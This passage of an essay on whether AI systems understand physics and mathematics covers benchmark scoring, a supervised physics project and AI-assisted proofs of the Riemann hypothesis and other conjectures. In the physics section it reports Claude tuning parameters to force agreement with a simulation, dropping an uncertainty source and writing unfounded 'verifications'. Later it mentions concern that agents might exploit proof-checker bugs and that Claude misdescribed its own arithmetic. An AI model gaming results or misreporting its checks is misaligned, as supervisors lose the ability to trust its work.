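The same model's score rose from 32% to 83%, even though the wording of the problems was the same. The main reason can't be that the Yale team covered only 56 of the 70 problems. A score of 32.3% is about 23 problems, and even if all 23 had been among the 56, the score would have been only 40%. Tools probably helped, since the Yale team let GPT-5.6 Sol use them, while Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* runs the original problems without an agent harness, the software that lets a model work with tools. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had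 no tools in either evaluation, and its score rose from 18% to 55%, with the repairs included. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of GPT-5.6 Sol's rise to differences in evaluation. They had no access to the official solutions and derived their own, so some doubt remains about who was right on particular problems.

Some of the questions were faulty. One asked for the lowest energy of a well-known model of spins on a honeycomb, to three decimal places, without giving the formula for the energy. Physicists write such spins in either of two conventions, and the values in one are half those in the other. Each term in the energy multiplies two spins, so the energies differ by a factor of four. An AI system could therefore do all the physics correctly and get no marks because it used the other convention.

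The CritPt benchmark has since been revised. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that seven leading models solved 30 of the 70 revised problems in all five attempts, and now uses only the other 40 in its index. In October, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on those 40, GPT-6.1 Sol 69% and Claude Opus 5.5 61%, all with a tool for running code. If GPT-6 Astra solves the easier 30 every time, it would score about 84% on the full set. By November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on the 40 harder problems and GPT-6.2 Astra second. The best score on the original version is Fable 5.2's 35.7%, and anyone who saw only that figure would badly underestimate current models.

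### A research calculation under supervision

Even in a hard benchmark problem, the question is already chosen and an answer is known to exist. In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a particle theorist at Harvard, tried something closer to real research. His article *Vibe physics* (2026), published on the website of Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes how he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a whole project. He allowed himself only written instructions. He did not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could pass on work by other AI models.

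When electrons and positrons collide, they can produce a spray of particles, and physicists describe its shape with a number called the C-parameter. If only three particles come out, they lie in a plane, and C can't exceed ¾. Higher values require at least four particles, so the predicted distribution has a kink at ¾, where the standard approximations give nonsense. Schwartz wanted a corrected prediction there. He chose the problem because the methods were established and he was confident he could do it himself. It was the kind of project he would give a second-year graduate student.

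He first asked several leading models for the finished paper in a single request, and all failed. So he had three models draw up a plan of 102 tasks, and Claude worked through it, keeping a written summary of each task. Claude got an old simulation program running, did the calculus and algebra, fitted curves and searched the literature. After three days he had a 20-page draft that looked professional.

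When he read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make its plots agree with the simulation instead of looking for the mistakes that made them disagree. In one plot, it had dropped a source of uncertainty because the uncertainty band looked too wide, then smoothed the curve. It had also written "verifications" of formulas that contained coefficients found nowhere in the paper.

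The most serious error was in the factorization formula, on which everything else in the paper depended. The formula splits the prediction into separate pieces for the initial collision, the narrow jets of particles and the faint radiation between them. Claude had carried it over unchanged from a different physical system. The result looked natural, and Schwartz himself took hours to confirm that it was wrong. He then told Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new function from first principles. Claude derived the function and corrected the formula.

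So the model could do the derivation but hadn't noticed that one was needed. Claude also didn't know which of the field's standard checks to make, but when Schwartz named one, it understood him immediately and finished in about five minutes, where a student might have needed two weeks. Similarly, some models recognised the impossible beams as impossible only when asked, and Hestenes's graduate students corrected their mistakes about Newton's third law after a few questions.

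A student would have learned from the project, but Claude kept going back to textbook conventions even after Schwartz had made it write down the ones they were using. When it turned formulas into code, it simplified them to match familiar examples. Other models caught some of its errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. But all three models sometimes missed the same term.

The finished paper contains a new factorization theorem and predictions that experiments can test. Schwartz estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. He concludes that AI models reached the level of a first-year graduate student, who mostly takes courses, in about August 2025 and the level of a second-year student by December. If the trend continues, he expects them to reach the level of a PhD graduate or a postdoc around March 2027.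 He thinks they still lack "taste", a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing.

This is only one project, and the person who supervised it also judged it. The "second-year level" rating averages over very uneven abilities, since Claude was far faster than any student at calculation but much less honest about what it had checked. For the question of understanding, the wrong formula matters more than the rating, because Claude used a result outside the conditions that made it true and it took an expert to notice.

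### Whether the same mistakes persist

Claude Opus 4.5 is now an old model. The best evidence on newer models comes from the Yale team, who examined 45 problems that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at most once in four attempts, even after the repairs. Only six were from CritPt and five from CMT-Benchmark, so these failures are no longer typical, though some are recognisably the same mistake.

In one problem, three of four attempts used a minus sign from a published paper on a related quantity. The paper was correct, but its sign didn't apply to the calculation in the problem. Claude made the same mistake on a larger scale with the factorization formula.

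Other attempts overlooked a case that the question allowed, and so solved a simpler system than the one described. One problem in CMT-Benchmark described electrons that attract one another and can hop between sites. All four attempts accepted that the system was a superconductor, but the question explicitly allowed the hopping rate to be zero. The electrons could then still form pairs but couldn't move, so no current could flow. In a CritPt problem, all four attempts left out the complex phases of certain quantities, and one openly assumed that the quantities were real.

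Sometimes the model got the physics right but answered a different question from the one asked. In one problem, it had to find three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, and add them. In all four attempts, it found the right numbers but added their reciprocals instead. This looks like carelessness, or habit, since physicists usually need the reciprocals of these numbers. It is weak evidence about whether the model understands the theory.

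Longer projects are still harder. Sous, who worked on the audit, wrote in *Is Physics Dead?* (September 2026) that models still drift during a research project, forget what they have already established and struggle to find the next useful step. The Yale team also set AI agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics, using methods that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made much less progress in physics and did not fully solve any of the problems.

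One reason, Sous suggests, is that much of the skill in physics lies in finding an idealisation that keeps only the few features of a system that matter. In 1983, Robert Laughlin explained the fractional quantum Hall effect by guessing a formula for the joint state of a vast number of electrons, which nobody could have calculated directly. Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher studied phase transitions in three dimensions by solving the problem in 4 − ε dimensions, for small ε, and then setting ε to 1. Problems with a single checkable answer hardly test this skill, because whoever wrote the question has already chosen the idealisation.

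### Low scores and rising scores

Faulty marking explains part of the low scores of late 2025, and the length of the problems may explain more, so the scores did not show that the models lacked a grasp of physics. As in the Tower of Hanoi, small errors accumulate over many steps. On a ten-step problem, raising the accuracy of each step from 90% to 98% raises the score from about 35% to 82%, even if the solver knows the theory no better.

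High scores on these problems are still better evidence of understanding than high scores on exercises. The solutions are unpublished, so a solver can't recall them, and the wording often doesn't reveal the method. A solver that doesn't grasp the theory's structure is less likely to do well on these problems than on textbook exercises. How much less likely is hard to say, because many CritPt problems are variations on published results, and a developer could train a model on thousands of similar variations.

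Research skill also differs from understanding in people. Chung and colleagues point out that many new papers are fairly straightforward combinations of earlier steps, and Schwartz says that graduate students often put their names to papers they can't fully understand. Someone can also explain mechanics very well, including where it fails, without ever having an original idea. An AI system may therefore understand a theory without being able to do research with it, or do research by relying on its supervisor's understanding.

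### Finding a law by experiment

Making the solver find a force law is a harder test than giving it an exercise with a changed one. Suppose an agent can place two bodies at any distance in a simulation and measure the force between them. At distance 1 it measures 8.00. Newton's law predicts 2.00 at distance 2, but the agent measures 1.41. The force has fallen by a factor of 5.66, which is 2^2.5, so it may be proportional to 1/r^2.5. It may also fall exponentially, since an exponential curve can fit the same two measurements. At distance 4, the power law predicts 0.25 and the exponential about 0.04. An agent that chooses to measure there, instead of at distance 1.5, has worked out what each law implies and where they disagree. That choice is better evidence that the agent grasps the structure of the theory than the final formula is.

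*NewtonBench* (2025) tests language models in roughly this way, with 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. It alters known laws so that recalling the real ones isn't enough, and the models have to choose their own experiments. The strongest models found many of the laws, but they succeeded much less often when the law was part of a more complicated system or the measurements contained a little noise. Giving the stronger models a tool for running code sometimes made them do worse, because they stopped exploring early and accepted a formula that fitted the data they already had.

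Finding a formula is only part of finding a theory. In these tests, the designers have already chosen force, mass and distance as the quantities to measure, a choice that took physicists a very long time. An often-cited success, *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), trained a network on 30 years of motion of the Sun, planets and larger moons, then used symbolic regression to extract the inverse-square law from it. The network also worked out the bodies' masses. But the researchers had given it part of the theory by building in Newton's second and third laws of motion. Liu and colleagues' orbit model similarly computed forces after they had limited it to two past positions.

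### Training on texts from before a theory

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that would supply no such framework. Developers would train a model only on texts from before 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911, astronomers had published evidence that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain, and mathematicians had published the geometry Einstein would need. The test also has a natural intermediate stage, because in 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by about 0.83 arcseconds, roughly half the value his finished theory gives.

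The main difficulty is keeping later knowledge out of the training data. If a developer collects 100 million documents and 99.99% of them have the right date, 10,000 modern ones remain. Old books may also contain modern introductions and footnotes. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English texts from before 1931. They filtered the texts for anachronisms, but the model's output still included some facts about the Second World War. Such leaks are a minor flaw in a model meant to imitate conversation in 1930, but they could invalidate a test of discovery, since a single modern page on curved spacetime would reveal the central idea of general relativity.

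The examiners can leak knowledge too. They know which of the many puzzles of 1911 turned out to matter, so asking about Mercury and the speed of light in the same question is a large hint. If they use a modern language model to train the old one to answer questions, or to pick its most promising answers, the modern model's knowledge of relativity may influence the result.

A failure would also tell us very little about understanding. Thousands of physicists in 1911 understood Newton's theory but did not discover general relativity, and a model trained on the much smaller body of text from that time would be weaker than today's models in every other way. A more useful test might be to teach such a model general relativity through a short introduction with no worked exercises, and then ask it to derive the bending of starlight and say when Newton's theory is still accurate enough. As with the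 orbit models, examiners would control what the model had been taught.

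## Machine proofs of open conjectures

AI systems have achieved much more in mathematics than in physics research. In 2026 they settled a series of conjectures that specialists had been unable to settle for decades, so no textbook or website could have contained the solutions. If any performance so far shows that an AI system understands a theory, these results should. Mathematicians disagree about what the results mean, partly because they ask different questions: whether a theorem is true, whether the system that proved it understands it, and whether people gain any understanding from the proof.

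### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of these conjectures, the Riemann hypothesis, dates from 1859 and concerns the prime numbers. If each whole number x above 1 had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to one million. The true count is 78,498, which is 129 fewer. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) explains that, according to the hypothesis, the error for the primes up to n is never much more than √n, which is 1,000 here.

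The size of the error depends on where the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the primes, equals zero. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. By October 2026, AI had proved that they all lie within 3/8 of that line, which limits the error to roughly n^(7/8). For the primes up to 10²⁴, this limit is about 10²¹, and the full hypothesis would lower it to about 10¹².

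On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised form of it. His announcement was four pages long (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). He published the proof only in Lean, as about 17 million lines of code, because a written version would have taken more than 250,000 pages. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in July forecasters had expected a solution in the 2040s, and that a week before the announcement they expected one in about 2035.

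Alpöge started from a related problem, already solved, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One solution, by Sergei Stepanov, uses multiplicity. For example, the polynomial (x − 1)²(x − 2)² has degree 4 and equals zero at two points, each with multiplicity 2. In general, if a non-zero polynomial of degree d equals zero at N points, each with multiplicity at least m, then N × m ≤ d. One can therefore show that there are few points of some kind by building a non-zero polynomial of low degree that equals zero at all of them with high multiplicity. But finding multiplicities means taking derivatives, which whole numbers don't have.

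In the account that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he knew how to combine two ideas in a simplified case and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. They then tried chains of theta lifts, an existing tool that turns functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each link would play the role of one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested that a sum over the numbers up to X needed a chain of about √X links, or 1,000 links for a sum up to one million. Alpöge describes this as one of tens of such surprises and says Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end.

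Some commentators give more of the credit to Alpöge. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Persiflage (2026), a number theorist who blogs under that name, suspects in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that Alpöge's skill with AI systems contributed, as did better models and more computing power, but doesn't know how much each mattered.

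Alpöge says that the guiding analogy was his, but that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics later in the argument. His expertise therefore can't explain the success of the parts he hadn't mastered. In Matthew Schwartz's physics project, by contrast, the supervisor knew the field well enough to find the crucial error himself.

Human guidance explains even less of what OpenAI released on 6 October. The release contained 372 results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

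### Checking 17 million lines

Nobody has read the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the theorem is true. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) explains that about a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". A person can check such a list without understanding it. Lean uses a more elaborate logic and checks proofs by computer.

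People still have to check that the code proves the right statement and doesn't exploit a fault in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the announcement. Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files of the code without an error. His record, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also shows that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

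It was reasonable to worry about a fault in Lean, because in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people wondered if an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the proof. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the programmer Joachim Breitner says he has never seen an agent try this unless someone had told it to. Even so, he had just written a checker that comes with a formal proof that it is reliable. It accepted Alpöge's proof, as did several checkers by other people.

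### A proof that people have read

On the day of the announcement, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well mathematicians had digested them (Tao 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He put a proof about the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluid flow, first and the Riemann proof last. The Euler proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, even with no outside force acting on it. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote it with a great deal of help from AI, and people can read it.

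Alpöge and Buckmaster had published a related result in September, for a fluid under a smooth outside force. Tao (2026) described the proof's strategy after Buckmaster explained the main ideas to him by phone. It adds finer and finer ripples to a flow. The broad flow makes each new ripple grow exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the broad flow.

A simplified version shows how this can lead to a breakdown. Suppose the first ripple takes one second to grow until it dominates the flow, a finer ripple on top of it takes half a second, the next takes a quarter, and so on. Infinitely many ripples then dominate in turn within two seconds. Each is steeper than the last, so the steepness of the flow grows without limit as the two seconds run out.

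Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach earlier, but in comparable problems the outside force they used was not completely smooth. The new proof removed that limitation. AI contributed significantly to the arguments, and the two mathematicians spent weeks reworking them into an acceptable form.

Experts can see that the readable proof contains real ideas and how those ideas fit into the subject, but they can't easily tell which ideas came from the AI systems. Proofs that came straight from a system are better evidence of what it can do alone, but they are much harder to read.

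### What memory and search can explain

A system can't recall a proof that doesn't exist yet, so recall of whole solutions can't explain these results. It could still recall the parts. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Much human research also draws on earlier work, and the difficulty is finding which parts fit together.

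A system could not feasibly find a long proof by trying every combination of steps. If each step offered only ten plausible moves, a proof with 1,000 steps would have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible routes. Pagel, a mathematician, makes the same point. She says the systems choose a plan of attack, divide the problem into smaller claims and work on these separately. Often many agents run at once, while others abandon the dead ends. She thinks this is more like a research team's work than calculation.

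A system that often makes mistakes can still produce a very long proof if a proof checker tests each part. Suppose a proof consists of 1,000 lemmas, which are smaller results that lead to the main one, and the system can prove each lemma in one attempt out of ten. If a checker identifies the successful attempts, the system needs about 10,000 attempts in total. Without a checker, the chance that a single attempt at the whole proof gets every lemma right is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

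The checker also hides a weakness relevant to understanding. In earlier tests, models often used a theorem where its conditions didn't hold. Lean rejects any such step, so a finished formal proof contains none, however many times the system tried one. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris who uses language models constantly, describes their unchecked work in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). He is especially worried by passages in which an extra assumption slips in or a theorem doesn't apply. He says a model can surround one such mistake with a lot of sensible mathematics, and that finding it takes expertise. He asks two or three other models to look for faults, but doesn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because they tend to make related errors.

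A proof checker can't choose the lemmas. When a system works from a single prompt, nobody else chooses them either, so at least some of OpenAI's October results show that systems can plan a new proof. This ability might come from understanding how the field's ideas relate to each other, or from having learned which moves tend to be useful, as a strong chess program has.

Another pair of proofs shows how hard it is to tell these apart. For a table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables the number of terms grows explosively. Mathematicians know a shortcut for the determinant, and since the late 1970s they had conjectured that the permanent has none. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of this on 23 November, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. For an n-by-n table, Anthropic's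 proof gives a minimum number of steps of

n^(c(log n)^(1/3)),

where c is a positive constant. OpenAI's has 1/4 in place of 1/3, and possibly a different constant. Either way, the exponent keeps growing with n, so the number of steps eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. The different bounds suggest that the systems did not simply produce the same argument.

Both proofs exclude number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. In such a system, adding a number is the same as subtracting it, so the permanent equals the determinant and the shortcut works for both. Knowing where a result stops being true is part of structural grasp. But any correct proof must exclude these number systems, because the claim is false in them, so someone would have to ask the AI systems to learn whether they know why.

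### An answer or a solution

Several critics deny that such proofs solve the problems at all. In September, after OpenAI announced a solution to another famous problem about fluids, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguished two notions of proof in *After Math* (2026). A proof in the logical sense is a valid deduction that a machine can check. A proof in the intelligible sense lets mathematicians grasp what makes the theorem true, explain it to one another and use the ideas elsewhere. The two used to go together because nobody could construct a very complicated deduction without first grasping the main ideas. AI can now produce the first without the second, and De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real solution needs both.

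They apply this standard to human work too, where an intelligible idea is not enough without a complete proof. William Thurston proved an important theorem about three-dimensional spaces in the 1970s, and two other mathematicians later used it as an example of how a great insight with an incomplete proof can slow a field's progress.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede add an argument about trust. Someone who follows a proof has a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. A reader who can't follow the Riemann proof has to trust something other than their own understanding. That is true, but the reader can trust software instead of Alpöge's word, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the checkers. Dozens of people have compiled the code.

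Stepan Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, points out that mathematicians have long held two standards of proof. They boasted that their results were absolutely certain because they met Hilbert's definition of a proof, yet as far as he knows, nobody ever tried to publish proofs written strictly in Hilbert's system. He calls the boast "a convenient lie". People already use programs that nobody understands, such as the neural networks that beat chess grandmasters or tell cats from dogs. It isn't obvious why a proof should have to be intelligible to be correct if a program doesn't.

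Idrissi takes a middle position. He values understanding more than solved problems, and if an AI system settled a question that had bothered him for years, he wouldn't consider the work finished until he knew why the answer was true. But he also thinks that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable, whether or not the proof is illuminating. His view seems the most reasonable. As Pagel notes, mathematicians have spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those theorems now hold without the "if", even for people who will never follow the proof, so it is an exaggeration to call the result empty.

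People have gained much more certainty than understanding from the new proofs. Huiberts (2026) argues in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are well known, and that OpenAI failed in this duty when it spread 372 results over 719 files. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) write in *oai-math-revised* that the papers are often hard to understand and short of citations. A group of mathematicians has started a public project to rewrite them.

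In early September, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution could set a field back. He was discussing whether fluid equations can break down, a question whose answer would hardly change weather forecasting. The problem was valuable mainly because working on it was likely to produce new methods, and a solution that nobody can learn from could remove that value.

Tao has also proposed a way to learn from these proofs. After a proof in October that exceptional zeros called Siegel zeros do not exist, he posted a sketch of the argument. In *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026), he then suggested that people use AI to explore such arguments on the older problem of which numbers share a special property of 163. This property is why the formula n² + n + 41 gives its long run of primes. In the 1930s, number theorists knew nine such numbers and could show that there was at most one more. Later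 proofs ruled out the tenth. Tao was looking for what Kuhn called an exemplar, in this case a problem with a known answer that people can use to see how a new argument works.

### From human understanding to machine understanding

De Toffoli and Duede show that the mathematical community lacks something, but their argument doesn't settle whether the machine that produced a proof understands it when no person does.

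People can understand a theorem without giving anyone else a way to learn it. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis says that he never wrote down his best theorem. The proof felt obvious to him, but he had already left academia and founded a company, and he mentioned the result only in a remark on his last conference slide. Other mathematicians had no proof to read, but that wasn't evidence that Bessis didn't understand the theorem.

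A case from October suggests that a machine can also follow a proof that experts can't. One of OpenAI's results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to compute approximate answers even slightly better than the standard ones. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages that her husband published the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she said that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model what a main construction was supposed to guarantee, and it put together a reasonable answer from claims scattered across the paper. This is modest evidence, because a good index could also help to find scattered claims.

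A badly written proof may still be evidence about the AI system that wrote it. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), Stan Letovsky, who studied how people understand programs for his doctorate in the 1980s, suggests that a proof is more comprehensible if it is shorter, given a library of definitions and theorems that readers already share. Suppose a proof repeats the same 500-line argument in 1,000 places, which takes 500,000 lines. Stating the argument once as a lemma and citing it in one line each time would take only 1,500. Letovsky points out that an AI system may make its proofs needlessly long by failing to introduce definitions and lemmas.

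This is close to Wilkenfeld's account of understanding as compression. By that standard, 17 million lines look like poor understanding, and so does the unreleased written version, whose first theorem starts with the obvious fact that a number other than ½ is either larger or smaller than ½. But a system rewarded for correct proofs has little incentive to shorten them. Alpöge expects people to find much simpler versions soon. If the system can produce one when asked, the length of the original was a poor guide to what it understood.

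An AI system's written explanations are not a reliable guide either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, in a paper included in Torres's digest, found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's fluid result does not correspond to the written proof. Anthropic's researchers had seen something similar on a much smaller scale when Claude described carrying the 1 in a sum it had computed another way.

A better test would be to ask what happens if a premise changes, and number theory offers a good case. The Davenport–Heilbronn function has much the same symmetry as the Riemann zeta function, but it can't be written as a product with one factor for each prime, and some of its zeros lie off the critical line. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis must use some property that this function lacks, because otherwise the same argument would prove a false result about it. An examiner could ask the system to find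 the step of the proof that fails for the Davenport–Heilbronn function and explain whether the missing product is the reason. A system with structural grasp should be able to answer, and it could then try to teach the answer to a mathematician, as Krenn and colleagues' test requires.

### Definitions and theories

All the famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had already asked. Many mathematicians think it is more important to find the concepts that make good questions possible. Bessis quotes Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves, and illustrates it with his own career.

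Bessis considers Theorem 0.5 the second-best result of his career. It was easy to prove and, once he had the right framework, easy to state. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it natural. He replaced the axioms of an existing theory with slightly more general ones, and the old arguments then carried over almost mechanically. One of his new definitions later helped him settle a well-known conjecture. Settling it made his reputation, although he thinks the definitions were the better mathematics.

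If Bessis is right, theorems earned so much credit partly because they were a public sign of deeper work, including work on definitions. AI has made that sign less reliable. Sanderson, who makes popular films about mathematics, therefore proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that universities give academic credit for a "motivated explanation", much as they have for a new proof.

Letovsky sees the criticism of AI proofs as another case of moving the goalposts. The charge is partly unfair, because Thurston argued in a 1994 essay, long before AI could prove anything of interest, that mathematicians should judge their work by how much it advances human understanding. Idrissi cites that essay and denies that mathematicians are inventing a "consolation prize" for themselves.

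There is less evidence that AI systems can form useful concepts than that they can prove theorems. The best example is again the Unique Games proof. Proofs in this area use codes, which write a message in a form that lets a quick test detect errors. Moshkovitz says that the system invented a completely new and bizarre code, built by a recursive construction, and that it is neither of the two codes she would have expected. This is a good reason to credit the system with an idea, since an expert who knew the existing tools did not recognise the construction. But she also thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code, in which case the new one may turn out to be unnecessary.

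Idrissi, by contrast, reports that in his own use of the models available in September 2026, he has seen little sign of sustained theory-building or of an ability to decide which results a paper should be organised around. Pagel mentions a possible counterexample, a candidate quantum theory of gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran developed over months of close work with GPT-6 Astra. As with the Euler proof, it is hard to tell who contributed the concepts.

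Letovsky's idea about length suggests testing a machine's definitions by adding them to the shared library and seeing whether they shorten proofs of other theorems, including ones the machine wasn't working on when it introduced them. A code useful only for the Unique Games Conjecture would shorten them little. Bessis's definitions would do well, since other mathematicians used them in a 700-page book. Such uses take time to appear, and OpenAI published its new code only in October.
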